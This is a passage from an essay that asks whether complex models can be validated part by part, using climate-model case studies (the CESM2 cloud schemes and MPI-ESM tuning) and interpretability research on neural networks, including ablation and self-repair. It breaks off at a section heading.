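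The 1995 finding that clouds mattered was right, but many people overstated it by concluding that clouds were the dominant problem. Both errors cool the tropical ocean, and correcting either one moves the result in the right direction. Gleckler thought scientists might be able to separate the two errors only one model at a time, because the two processes are closely linked and their relation depends on each model's combination of parameterizations. He also warned that a model could produce a plausible total for the wrong reasons.

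### A model that ran too warm

The clearest single-model case comes from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR). When its scientists gave their new model, CESM2, updated data on greenhouse gas and aerosol emissions, the surface temperatures came out too high. To find out why, they ran the model nearly 300 times in different configurations. According to Mayernik's *Credibility via Coupling*, quoted by O'Loughlin, they concluded that the components producing clouds were "the primary cause of output changes", because cloud formation in the model depends on aerosols.

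O'Loughlin acknowledges that a holist could answer that the scientists found that the cloud components produced the excess warmth in conjunction with the rest of the model. This leaves open whether those components are themselves at fault and, if so, how much of the error they cause. O'Loughlin replies that one could say this about any diagnosis, and that if the objection held, Lenhard and Winsberg would have had no reason to cite evidence from AMIP and CMIP.

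Identifying the cloud scheme as the "primary cause" is enough for a modeler to decide where to work next. It does not establish that the scheme is wrong, because a correct scheme can also raise the temperature if the one it replaced was offsetting an error elsewhere in the model.

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the eventual warming after carbon dioxide in the air doubles. Several models in CMIP's sixth phase, including CESM2, had sensitivities above the range that scientists consider likely. Castillo Brache (2022), in *Fixing High-ECS Models*, describes how scientists replaced schemes one by one and concluded that more realistic clouds were probably responsible for the high sensitivities. The newer models represented the present climate better but gave less believable sensitivities. Castillo Brache suggests that a repair to the clouds might work only because something else in the model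 compensates, and concludes that one-by-one replacement answers much of the challenge from holism but has limits.

A team led from NCAR has since put such replacements to a demanding test by simulating the last ice age. Evidence such as ocean sediments indicates that the world was then about 4.4 to 6.8 °C colder than before industrialization. The team ran CESM2 on a coarser grid than usual, replaced its new cloud schemes with older ones, and tried two fixes to the microphysics, the part of the model that handles droplets and ice crystals.

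| Version of CESM2 | Ice-age cooling (°C) | Climate sensitivity (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| All cloud schemes replaced with older ones | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| Only ice formation replaced | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| Only microphysics replaced | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| Only turbulence and shallow clouds replaced | 8.9 | 6.2 |
| Repair 1: an inappropriate limit on cloud ice removed | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| Repair 2: shorter time steps in the microphysics | 8.2 | 4.8 |
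| Both repairs | 6.4 | 4.0 |

These numbers partly support both sides. They point to ice formation and microphysics, not turbulence, as sources of the excess sensitivity, and holists consider this kind of attribution out of reach. But replacing the three schemes one at a time changes the sensitivity by −2.3, −1.8 and +0.1 °C, a total of −4.0, while replacing all the cloud schemes together changes it by only −2.4. Because the effects overlap, there is no correct answer to how much of the excess belongs to ice formation. The two repairs overlap much less, lowering the sensitivity by 1.1 and 1.3 °C separately and by 2.1 together. So even within one model, whether "the extent to which" a part contributes has a clear meaning depends on the part.

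Twentieth-century warming could not have distinguished the standard model from the repaired one, because both reproduce it well. The standard model does so perhaps because it exaggerates both the warming from greenhouse gases and the cooling from aerosols. The ice age distinguishes the two versions because it was so different from the present, just as a second measurement under changed conditions distinguished A from B in the toy model.

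The argument about ice formation is still not settled. Clouds below freezing contain a mixture of ice and liquid water. According to *On the links between ice nucleation, cloud phase, and climate sensitivity*, the ice scheme affects CESM2's sensitivity mainly by changing the global proportion of ice to liquid. When the model was held to the proportion that satellites observe, very different ice schemes all led to clouds that strongly amplified warming. On this account, the new scheme raised the sensitivity mainly by reducing an old error. The merits of a component can therefore depend on the rest of the model, since this scheme contained a fault yet seemed to produce more realistic clouds than a corrected version did.

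### Repairs, tuning and errors that cancel

Modelers at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg also saw a repair make a model worse. Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020) recount in *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model* that the modelers found several programming errors in their atmosphere model, which affected energy conservation and the treatment of partial cloud cover. After they corrected these errors, the model's climate sensitivity roughly doubled, to about 7 °C.

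They needed a quick way to find the reason, since measuring the sensitivity properly takes weeks or months of computing. They ran the atmosphere alone for ten simulated years, first with observed sea temperatures and then with the sea 4 °C warmer everywhere. The change in the planet's energy balance per degree of warming, λ, gave an estimate based on the old model:

new sensitivity ≈ old sensitivity × (old λ / new λ).

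The new λ was about half the old one, which implied that sensitivity had doubled from 3.5 °C to about 7 °C. Because the two runs finished overnight, the modelers could test one change after another. They found that low tropical clouds were disappearing rapidly as the simulated climate warmed. The most effective control by far was the rate at which air rising in shallow clouds mixes with the surrounding air, and increasing it could largely eliminate the rise in sensitivity. The finished model had a sensitivity of about 2.8 °C, close to the target of 3 °C.

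The Hamburg modelers understood their model well enough to name the clouds, the mechanism and the parameter. However, they raised the mixing rate to keep the model from warming too much over the twentieth century, although no measurement of mixing had shown the old value to be wrong. They also did not constrain the individual cloud effects. Adjusting a parameter can reduce an error that comes from somewhere else, just as turning down a radiator can cool a room overheated by sunlight.

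Their experience also shows that a finding about one version of a model may not hold for the next. In *Tuning the climate of a global model* (2012), Mauritsen and other colleagues had compared three plausible ways of tuning the institute's previous model and found that tuning affected its climate sensitivity less than they had expected. In the next version, after the repairs, a single tuning parameter had a very large effect on climate sensitivity.

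The 2012 comparison is also evidence that more than one combination of parameter values can be consistent with observations. *A caveat note on tuning* describes the likely drawbacks of choosing among them by tuning. In experiments with many altered versions of a simplified climate model, tuning could improve the match with the past, but it brought the model no closer to the true physics and did not significantly improve projections of the future. It also created offsetting errors in different sub-models, which would hamper later development.

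Modelers can sometimes detect offsetting errors. A model that is too sensitive to greenhouse gases can still show the right amount of warming over a century if its aerosols cool too much. But aerosol pollution and greenhouse gases did not rise in step, so the two errors cannot cancel equally well in every decade. Mauritsen and Roeckner found that such a combination would have made their model colder than the observations in the second half of the twentieth century. Because they tuned the model to match past warming, they can no longer count the match as independent evidence for it. They cite a survey of 23 modeling centers in which 35 percent called twentieth-century warming an important target in development and 30 percent did not consider it at all.

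Newer methods of calibration weaken one of Lenhard's premises, that modelers have to adjust parameters one at a time because a joint search costs too much. Bonnet, Pastori and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning the ICON-A 2.6.4 climate model*, address this cost directly with emulators and a procedure called history matching. An emulator is a cheap statistical imitation of the model, fitted to a limited number of real runs, which can then estimate the output for a great many combinations of parameters. History matching uses those estimates to discard the combinations that disagree too strongly with observations. A usual measure of disagreement is

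I = |observed − emulated| / √(σ²_obs + σ²_em + σ²_model),

where the three variances describe the uncertainty in the observation, in the emulator and in the model's own structure. Modelers commonly discard any combination for which I exceeds 3.

Applied to the toy model, this method would keep every pair of values for A and B that adds up to about 8, and would discard most of them only after someone supplied the second measurement. Its main benefit is that it lets modelers see how many combinations the data allow, whereas manual tuning gave them only one. Errors can still cancel. If the code that calculates how light passes through clouds is faulty, calibrating against satellite measurements of radiation will push the simulated clouds away from real ones, however thorough the search.

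### Neural networks as sub-models

Some climate scientists have replaced parts of a model's physics with neural networks. They train a network on a detailed simulation to predict how clouds and other small-scale processes heat and moisten a column of air, test it on data not used in training, and then connect it to the rest of an atmosphere model. This is close to a direct experiment on modular validation, because the same component is tested both alone and within the larger model.

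A network that scores well in the first test can still fail the second, where its errors affect its later inputs. Suppose each time step adds a small error ε and multiplies the existing error by g. Testing the network in isolation measures ε but reveals little about g. The accumulated error never exceeds 10ε if g is 0.9, but it reaches about 138,000ε after 100 steps if g is 1.1.

In 2018, Noah Brenowitz and Christopher Bretherton trained a neural network to be accurate over several time steps instead of one, which kept it stable in a single column of air. When they connected such a network to a three-dimensional model of the atmosphere, the simulations crashed within a few days. To diagnose the problem, they analyzed how the network responded to small changes in its inputs, and they reported in 2019 that it relied heavily on the close association between rainfall and the state of the air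 more than 10 kilometers up. When they removed the high-altitude inputs, the coupled simulations became stable, although their average climate still drifted slowly.

The failure supports the holists, since isolated tests had missed the problem and the researchers discovered it only through the crash. They then found the cause by studying the network itself, which supports the holists' opponents.

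Another remedy is to train the network inside the model. NeuralGCM, which Dmitrii Kochkov and colleagues at Google described in 2024, combines a conventional solver for large-scale air motion with a neural network for the remaining processes. The program can calculate how each weight in the network affects the forecast error, even after the solver has acted on the network's output many times. During training, the developers compared the model's forecasts with a reconstruction of past weather and gradually lengthened the forecasts from six hours to five days. The trained model forecasts weather well and can run for decades, although only 22 of 37 simulations meant to last 40 years remained stable to the end.

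Training a network inside the full model helps because the network learns to handle the consequences of its own errors. But this also tunes every weight in the network against the full model's output, so the network may learn to offset faults in the solver. If it does, there is little reason to expect it to work equally well with a different solver. Training this way can therefore improve the full model's performance while making the network harder to validate separately.

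### The diagnoses nobody published

These are all case reports, and scientists are more likely to write up a diagnosis that succeeded than months of work that led nowhere. Suppose modelers attempt 100 diagnoses, succeed in 20, and publish 90 percent of the successes but only 10 percent of the failures. The literature will then contain 18 successes and 8 failures, a success rate of 69 percent when the true rate is 20 percent. A few good cases can refute the claim that diagnosis is impossible, but cases collected this way cannot show how often it works, no matter how many there are.

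Hindsight is a further problem because a climate model has many sub-models, and an expert who already knows the error can often find a physical story that connects it to one of them. O'Loughlin recommends that scientists write down which errors they expect from which sub-models before they look at the output. He also proposes an "error repertoire", a shared list of past errors that records how scientists detected each one and how far they localized it. If the list also included errors that modelers failed to localize, they could calculate a success rate. The closest existing equivalent is AMIP's set of 26 diagnostic subprojects. O'Loughlin reports that several of them identified sources of error, but not how many of the others tried and failed.

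## Whether the argument carries over to neural networks

Lenhard and Winsberg base their argument on three features of climate models: sub-models interact while the model runs, developers add kludges, and later parts come to depend on earlier ones. Each feature has a counterpart in a trained neural network, usually a more extreme one. But a network is much easier to experiment on than a climate model, so the conclusion could be less true of networks even if the premises are truer.

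### The premises, one at a time

Only the premise about interaction is partly weaker for networks. In a climate model, clouds affect the ground and the ground affects the clouds within the same run. When a typical network computes a single answer, earlier layers affect later ones but not the reverse, so changing a neuron in the tenth layer changes nothing in the first nine. There is feedback when a language model writes a text, because each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next.

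Tuning, by contrast, is total. Climate modelers tune a couple of dozen parameters in a cloud scheme and leave the equations for large-scale motion alone. Gradient descent usually adjusts every weight at every step. To see how this ties the weights together, take a network with only two, whose output is y = vwx, and train it to give 6x. With the loss L = ½(vwx − 6x)², the slopes are

∂L/∂w = v(vw − 6)x² and ∂L/∂v = w(vw − 6)x².

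The slope for each weight depends on the other weight. When w is 1, training raises it if v is 2 but lowers it if v is 10. Training can end at any pair whose product is 6, such as 2 and 3 or 1 and 6, depending on the starting values.

All of these pairs give the same output for every x, so no further data could distinguish between them, and it makes no sense to ask whether 2 is the correct value for w. In the toy climate model, by contrast, 4 was the wrong value for A because the real process contributed 3, and a second measurement could reveal this.

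Nobody specified what w was for, either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that neural networks "aren't built; they're grown". The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) likewise observe in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that components take on specialized roles during training that programmers do not usually anticipate. By contrast, someone who writes a cloud scheme intends it to represent clouds and can notice when it does something else.

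Gradient descent also produces something like kludges. Suppose a network computes y = x + b₁ + b₂ and should simply return x. The first layer starts with b₁ = 1, which makes the output wrong, and the second starts with b₂ = 0. The slope of the loss is the same for both numbers, so training lowers them by equal amounts and stops at b₁ = 0.5 and b₂ = −0.5. Half of the fault remains in the first layer, and the second layer now has an opposite fault that cancels it. But 0.5 is a fault only if the first layer should have passed x on unchanged, and nobody had decided that it should. How much of a large network consists of such arrangements is an empirical question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks memorize answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb, but cite others that have learned genuine algorithms.

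Training produces entrenchment because every step starts from the current weights. Later layers learn to use whatever the earlier layers already compute, and fine-tuning modifies a network that already works. However, networks are less rigid than old code, because further training readjusts all the dependent weights automatically, whereas a programmer who changes a routine that twenty others use has to repair the others by hand. After such retraining, a researcher's findings about the readjusted parts may no longer hold.

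In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described the practical consequences, which they called CACE, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If engineers add, drop or alter one input signal and retrain, the weights on all the other signals may change. For example, suppose a model estimates the temperature from two identical thermometers. Starting from zero, gradient descent gives each a weight of 0.5. If someone removes one thermometer and retrains the model, the weight on the other rises to 1, although that thermometer has not changed. Sculley and colleagues also warned that improving one of several models whose outputs are combined can make the combination less accurate, much as repairing A did in the toy climate model.

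But their slogan is about retraining. While the weights stay fixed, changing one neuron can affect only what is downstream of it, which a researcher can list exactly.

### What researchers can do to a network

Researchers can read every weight and activation in a network exactly, change any of them, and repeat the experiment with identical results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will. Climate modelers have nothing like it. The team in Hamburg considered a test quick if it finished overnight, while a researcher with a small language model can process a sentence, switch off a neuron and process the sentence again within seconds. Researchers can also easily follow Schneider's rule of changing one thing at a time, which AMIP could not follow.

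But changing one thing at a time does not show how parts work in combination. A network divided into 1,000 parts allows 1,000 single removals, 499,500 removals of two parts and about 166 million of three. Single removals are enough if the parts act almost independently, but a holist doubts that they do.

Lenhard's worry about kludges whose history people have forgotten also doesn't apply to networks, at least for their developers. A developer can keep the training data and copies of the weights from every stage, and can rerun the training if necessary. (Outsiders who use a commercial model generally have none of this.) But unlike a programmer's note, even a complete record of training gives no reason for a change to a weight except that it was meant to lower the error on certain examples.

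Kästner and Crook think this degree of access gives more hope of understanding networks than of understanding brains. They add that people can choose to develop networks that are easier to study. Their main case is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The team studied a circuit, a group of connected neurons that together do some job, which appeared to detect curves. It had about 50,000 weights and spanned five early layers. The researchers generated images that strongly activated particular neurons, grouped the neurons by what they responded to, and traced the connections back toward the input. They then tested the neurons on artificial curves with various colors and fills, to rule out that the neurons were detecting a few specific curved objects.

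Finally, one member of the team set the weights of a new circuit by hand, using only what the team had learned. The new circuit responded to the same images much as the original did. This is good evidence for the team's description, because a seriously mistaken description would probably have produced a circuit that behaved differently. But it is evidence about only one part of the network, and comparing the circuits' responses to curves falls short of predicting how the whole network will classify a photograph.

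Size is another possible obstacle. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, 3.5 million times as many as the curve circuit. Kästner and Crook reply that the same patterns can recur many times within a network and that a fairly abstract description is often enough. That may be true, but it depends on how repetitive large networks are, which one success in an image classifier cannot establish.

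Ayonrinde and Jaburi find the same access less reassuring. They think networks illustrate the pitfalls of reductionism, since people know everything about each part and still do not understand the system. The problem in the toy climate model was a missing measurement, but no measurement is missing for a network. Researchers lack a true description of it that is short enough to grasp. Whether one exists depends on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which in its weak form is the conjecture that humans can understand most of what matters in the behavior of a system like a neural network. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if the conjecture is true, but they offer no argument that it is.

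### The missing standard

A climate scientist who suspects a fault in the cloud scheme can compare the simulated clouds with satellite data because, as O'Loughlin and colleagues note, the components of climate models typically represent real processes. In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, the philosopher Kieval explains why most networks lack this advantage. In a linear statistical model, even a very large one, each coefficient measures how the prediction changes with a particular input variable. A weight deep inside a network has no presumed connection to anything in the world. Kieval thinks that interpretability methods only partly make up for this. They can show that a network uses information about some property, which helps to explain the network but not necessarily the thing it models.

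Researchers can still count the curves that a supposed curve detector misses, but that standard comes from their own interpretation of the circuit. A high count could mean that the circuit detects curves badly or that it detects something else well. This ambiguity doesn't arise for a cloud scheme, which is wrong if it produces the wrong clouds.

Kieval's remedy is to build theoretical knowledge into the design of the network, so that its structure has some meaning before training begins. O'Loughlin and colleagues make a similar recommendation to climate scientists who use AI. They distinguish three kinds of understanding:

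- **Instrumental understanding** is knowing how well a model performs on a test.
- **Statistical understanding** is being able to relate its outputs to its inputs, for example by identifying the regions of a weather map that most affect a forecast.
- **Component-level understanding** is being able to point to a part of the model as the reason that it fails or works well.

Most of the popular methods for explaining AI models provide only statistical understanding, and their explanations often conflict. In one study that O'Loughlin and colleagues cite, 84 percent of the practitioners interviewed had encountered conflicting explanations of the same model.

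They give three examples to show that component-level understanding is possible for AI models. In the first, Tom Beucler and colleagues trained networks to imitate convection, the rise of warm, moist air. One had extra layers that forced its output to conserve energy and water. An ordinary network without these layers was the most accurate in a climate like that of the training data, even though it broke the conservation laws by about 20 watts per square meter. In a climate 4 °C warmer, its violations grew to several hundred watts per square meter, and the network with the extra layers outperformed it. A third network, which was only penalized for violations during training, also did well in the warmer climate, so the extra layers were not the only way to achieve good performance. The advantage of the layers is that scientists know what they do and can rely on them to do it in any climate.

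The second example is a weather model that became unstable when it forecast more than about ten days ahead. Its developers suspected the Fourier transform, a mathematical step suited to flat surfaces that handles the Earth's poles badly. Boris Bonev and colleagues replaced it with a version designed for a sphere, and the model then stayed stable for up to a year.

In both cases, people had designed the component and knew its purpose before training started. Only the third example concerns parts that formed during training. David Bau and colleagues found groups of neurons in an image-generating network that controlled whether trees or doors appeared, and confirmed this by switching the neurons off. So the climate scientists' standard carries over well to the designed parts of a network, but the evidence that it carries over to the learned parts is a single case from outside climate science.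 O'Loughlin (2026), in *Earning Credibility in AI-Driven Climate Science*, defends component-level understanding because it lets scientists work out what would have happened if a part had been different. He grants that such explanations will remain incomplete where components interact nonlinearly.

### Parts that change their function

The holists' crucial step is to infer that nobody can assess a model's parts independently because the parts interact. Some philosophers of neuroscience argue similarly that brains cannot be divided into parts with functions of their own, because what a part does changes with the context, its interactions with other parts, and the structure of the whole network. In *Getting over Atomism*, Burnston (2019) replies that these facts refute only atomism, the view that scientists should define each part's function with little reference to the rest of the system and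 then explain the system from those functions.

He defends a weaker position, contextualism. It allows a part to do different things in different contexts and counts a brain as decomposable if it meets two conditions:

1. Within a given context, scientists can specify what each part is doing.
2. The parts differ in their profiles, that is, in how their functions vary from one context to another.

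Burnston's main illustration is MT, an area of the visual cortex that neuroscientists long regarded as specialized for motion. Later experiments showed that 94 percent of its cells also respond to depth, and that these responses predict animals' judgments of depth. MT therefore has no single function, and subdividing it would not isolate one, because the same cells respond to both motion and depth. Scientists can still specify what MT contributes to a particular task, and its range of contributions differs from that of V4, a neighboring area that handles color and shape. Some findings also carry over between contexts. MT represents depth whether or not the object is moving, so a result obtained with stationary objects holds for moving ones.

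Contextualism suits networks with superposition quite well. In the earlier example of French text and dogs, an atomist would look for one thing that h = f₁ − f₂ represents and find none. A contextualist can say that h measures French in texts without dogs, and dogs in texts that are not French. So Burnston's logical point holds here too, since a neuron with several roles does not show that a network is indecomposable. He does not claim that every system is decomposable, so any particular network may or may not be.

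Applying his view to a large language model raises two difficulties. The first is the number of contexts. If 20 yes-or-no circumstances can each alter what a part does, there are just over a million contexts (2²⁰) to consider. The approach is practical only if most circumstances make no difference to most parts, as movement makes no difference to MT's response to depth. The second is that researchers could defend any description by saying, after each failure, that the context had changed, so they have to say in advance where a description should hold.

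Contextualism also doesn't address Lenhard and Winsberg's worry about errors that cancel. Burnston defends assigning functions to parts, but in the toy climate model, everyone knows what A is for and B still hides A's error. And the people who most need modular validation want to know how a model will behave in situations that nobody has tried. Burnston accepts that contextual descriptions remain open to revision as scientists explore new contexts. That is reasonable in a research program, but it makes it hard to give a safety guarantee.

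### One decomposition or several

Many interpretability researchers hope to find the true parts of a network. A popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Depending on the settings, it may yield one broad feature or split it into several narrow ones, and researchers often treat this as a defect. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) think this reaction rests on an unexamined assumption that a network has one correct decomposition. Biologists study the same animal as a set of organs, as cells or as molecules, and none of these is the one correct division. Williams and colleagues propose judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

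If pluralism is right, a holist cannot argue that a network has no real parts merely because it can be divided in several ways. But pluralism makes modular validation harder. One useful decomposition might have a separate part for some dangerous behavior while another does not, and an engineer who has checked every part in one of them would still need a reason to think that those parts cover everything important.

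Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the opposite view on uniqueness. They believe a trained network contains one explanation of its own behavior, given by the computation it performs. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, so matching the final outputs is not enough. In the two-weight network, "double, then triple" and "triple, then double" always give the same answer, but only one of them matches the network's intermediate value.

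The two positions are more compatible than they look. The activations can show that a proposed sequence of steps is false, but people can still choose how much detail to include when they describe the computation. "Multiply by 6" is a good description of the two-weight network for someone who doesn't need the intermediate value. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say that the best explanation depends on what the interpreter wants to do with it.

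Kästner and Crook call their goal "holistic", meaning that researchers should explain how a network works as a whole, and they think the way to do this is to take it apart. They cite CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, which could mistake an apple for a phone if the apple had a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted this. Researchers who examined the network found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain.

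Findings like this do not yet explain the whole network. Modular validation depends on how circuits relate and combine, but *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, points out that researchers mostly study circuits individually.

### What each side should expect

Holists and decomposers, as one might call their opponents, expect different results from experiments on networks. One difference concerns removing parts in combination. Let D(i) be the rise in a network's error when a researcher removes part i, and D(i, j) the rise when parts i and j are both missing. The interaction between them is

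I = D(i, j) − D(i) − D(j).

Suppose that removing either part alone raises the error by 1. If removing both raises it by 2, then I is 0 and the parts contribute separately. If removing both raises it by 10, I is 8, which suggests that each part compensates when the other is removed. If removing both raises it by only 1, I is −1, as one would expect if the parts were successive steps in one process. A decomposer can accept some large interactions if they are few enough to list, but the holist expects them almost everywhere.

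| Experiment | The holist expects | The decomposer expects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one part | Damage to many unrelated abilities | Damage mostly to one ability, while removing a different part damages mostly another |
| Remove two parts together | An effect that the single removals do not predict, for most pairs | Roughly the sum of the two effects, with a limited number of exceptions |
| Apply a part's description to new kinds of input | Frequent failures | Success, or failure only in contexts that researchers named beforehand |
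| Fine-tune the network | Descriptions lapse throughout the network | Most descriptions survive |
| Predict the behavior of the whole from its parts | No improvement on extrapolating from tests of the whole | An improvement, especially on inputs unlike those already tested |

Some rows are more decisive than others. A moderate holist who accepts that scientists traced much of CESM2's excess warmth to its clouds can also accept that removing some part of a network damages one ability and leaves the rest intact. Researchers who run removal experiments should also remove random parts of the same size for comparison, because if a network has a lot of spare capacity, removing almost any part may do little harm.

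The last row is the one modular validation depends on, and it is the hardest to test fairly. Researchers would have to write down predictions of the whole network's behavior from its parts before running it. Other people, who had seen only the network's past test results, would have to make predictions for the same inputs.

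## Removing parts of trained networks to see what depends on them

Ablation means removing a component to see what changes. It is the most direct way to find out whether a trained network has separable parts, which decomposers expect and holists doubt.

### How an ablation works

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and a block of ordinary neurons. Each head and block adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers take as input. At the end, the model rescales this total and turns it into a score, or logit, for each possible next word. The higher a word's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns it.

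Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, remove a single attention head in four steps:

1. They run the model on a text and record the logit of the correct next word.
2. They run it on an unrelated text and save the head's output.
3. They run the first text again, substitute the saved output when the computation reaches that head, and let all later layers respond.
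4. They compare the new logit with the old one.

Because the outputs add up, researchers can also calculate a head's direct effect, which is the amount its own output adds to the correct word's logit. If no later component depended on the head, removing it would lower the logit by exactly this amount.

In the second step, researchers can replace the head's output with its output on another text (resample ablation), its average over many texts (mean ablation) or zeros (zero ablation). None of these truly removes the head, because the next layer always receives some number, and zero may be a very unusual one. Rushing and Nanda warn that an ablation can put the model into an internal state that no text would produce. When they zeroed one head in a small model, the logit of the correct word sometimes rose, even though the head had been raising it.

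Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such replacements on a single scale. They study models that judge whether a statement is true, and they pair each true statement with a false one that differs only in the fact asserted. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 4 on the false one. The midpoint, m = 5, carries no information about which is which. The dose of a replacement value v is

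λ = 2(m − v)/Δ,

where Δ is the activation on the partner statement minus the activation on the statement itself. For the true statement Δ is −2. Leaving the activation at 6 gives a dose of 1, replacing it with 5 gives 0, and replacing it with 4 gives −1, the signal of a false statement. Replacing it with zero gives −5, a signal for "false" five times as strong as a real false statement produces. For the false statement Δ is 2, so the same zero gives a dose of +5, and the ablation strengthens the very signal it was supposed to remove.

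Mean ablation does better on average, but it gives large doses to pairs whose activations differ only slightly. With resample ablation, the dose depends on which text supplies the replacement activations. So researchers who use any of these methods without calculating the dose don't know how much of the signal they removed.

### Self-repair

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". They found three heads that contribute strongly to the prediction "Mary", but removing all three barely affects the answer. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found that the gap between the logits of the right name and the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight other heads, which Wang and colleagues had named backups, almost tripled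 their combined contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68.

This is self-repair, in which removing a component changes later components in a way that partly makes up for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found it in a much larger model, a 32-layer version of DeepMind's Chinchilla with 7 billion weights. They removed whole attention layers while the model completed 1,209 factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They expected each removal to lower the logit by at least the layer's direct effect, since it might also disrupt later layers, but the drop was usually smaller. When they removed middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. These changes were most predictable at layer 23, where they explained 92 percent of the variance in how the network responded.

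This model showed self-repair even though DeepMind had trained it without dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected was the cause. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to rely on any of them. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself may occasionally break components and so favor networks that can work without them.

Rushing and Nanda tested for self-repair in several families of models by removing single attention heads while the models processed ordinary text. They found self-repair in every family, but it was incomplete and erratic. On some words it more than made up for the loss, so that removing a head improved the prediction.

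Rushing and Nanda identified two causes. One is the rescaling at the end of the model, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to that of the other components makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies what remains. Suppose the correct word has a logit of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head amplifies the rest by 2 percent. The new logit is 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79, so the drop is 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has compensated for the missing head. They estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as a rough indication.

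The other cause is erasure, in which later neurons subtract part of what an earlier component adds. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, the net contribution is 0.3. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

Erasure is the closest counterpart in networks to the toy climate model's compensating errors, but it has the opposite effect. In the climate model, B stayed the same when A changed, so a good repair looked harmful. The erasing neuron changes as soon as the head's output does, so the total barely changes and removing an important part looks harmless.

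### Why removing one part at a time misleads

A simple example is a network whose output is the sum of three parts, p, b and n. Part p always gives 1, part n always gives 0, and part b gives 1 − p, which is 0 as long as p is working. Removing b or n leaves the output at 1, and so does removing p, because b then rises to 1. Single removals therefore make p look as useless as n, although p produces the entire output of the intact network. The output falls to 0 only when both p and b are removed.

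Gong and colleagues prove that this can defeat any score that measures components one at a time in the intact network, because a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part. Their remedy is to choose a set of components S, measure every other component u both with S in place and with S removed, and rank the components by the difference:

growth of u = (effect of removing u without S) − (effect of removing u with S).

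Apart from how Gong and colleagues convert effects into magnitudes, this score is the interaction I between u and S, which holists and decomposers disagree about. In GPT-2 small, with the three name-writing heads as S, a randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best score based on the intact network alone. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell from 94 to 40 percent, so the ranking reflects which heads are missing and not just how badly the model has been disturbed.

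Removing the three heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would predict. Holists expect this kind of interaction, but most of it involves only eight of the remaining 141 heads, and a decomposer can easily list eight exceptions. The evidence from other tasks is weaker. In twelve tests covering four mechanisms, the ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair eleven times, but the average agreement was only 0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Someone also has to choose the set of heads, S. GPT-2 small has 487,344 possible sets of three heads, and Gong and colleagues knew which one to try because Wang and colleagues had already studied this task at length.

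Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backups lie dormant until something breaks. In four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, they found one or two neurons that carried between 53 and 57 percent of the model's ability to tell true statements from false ones. They then varied the dose to these neurons in steps and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the answer. Within the range of doses that occur naturally, the contributions followed an approximately straight line:

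contribution = own + γλ.

A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, which pushes against the signal in the intact model and pushes less as the signal weakens. Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at two others with a typical error of 9 percent of the component's range. On this account, removing a part weakens opposition that was already present, and no other component takes over.

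Ahmad and colleagues' account is more hopeful than that of Rushing and Nanda, who thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, researchers could often predict which parts will compensate before removing anything. The more closely the signal neuron's output weights matched the weights a later component uses to read the stream, the steeper that component's slope tended to be (a rank correlation of 0.73). Their account also fits the figures for GPT-2 small, where the backups were already contributing 0.57 before anyone removed the main heads.

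But the evidence comes mostly from one task with a one-word answer, and from components chosen because their weights favor or suppress words such as "true" and "false". In the task with Mary and John, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the law, all of them counterweights. They also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The two figures are not directly comparable, because removing a head shrinks the residual stream, and reversing a signal may not. Counterweights are probably a large part of self-repair but may not be all of it.

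Self-repair also makes "importance" ambiguous. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head is important if it has a large direct effect but the model fully compensates for its removal. The answer depends on the purpose. Explaining how the model found "Mary" requires knowing what the head contributes in a normal run, whereas deleting an unwanted ability requires knowing what the model can still do without the head. The drop after a single removal shows only the second. Repair is usually partial, and a few components matter much more than the rest, so Rushing and Nanda think single removals will still identify most of the important ones.

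### Separating functions that share neurons

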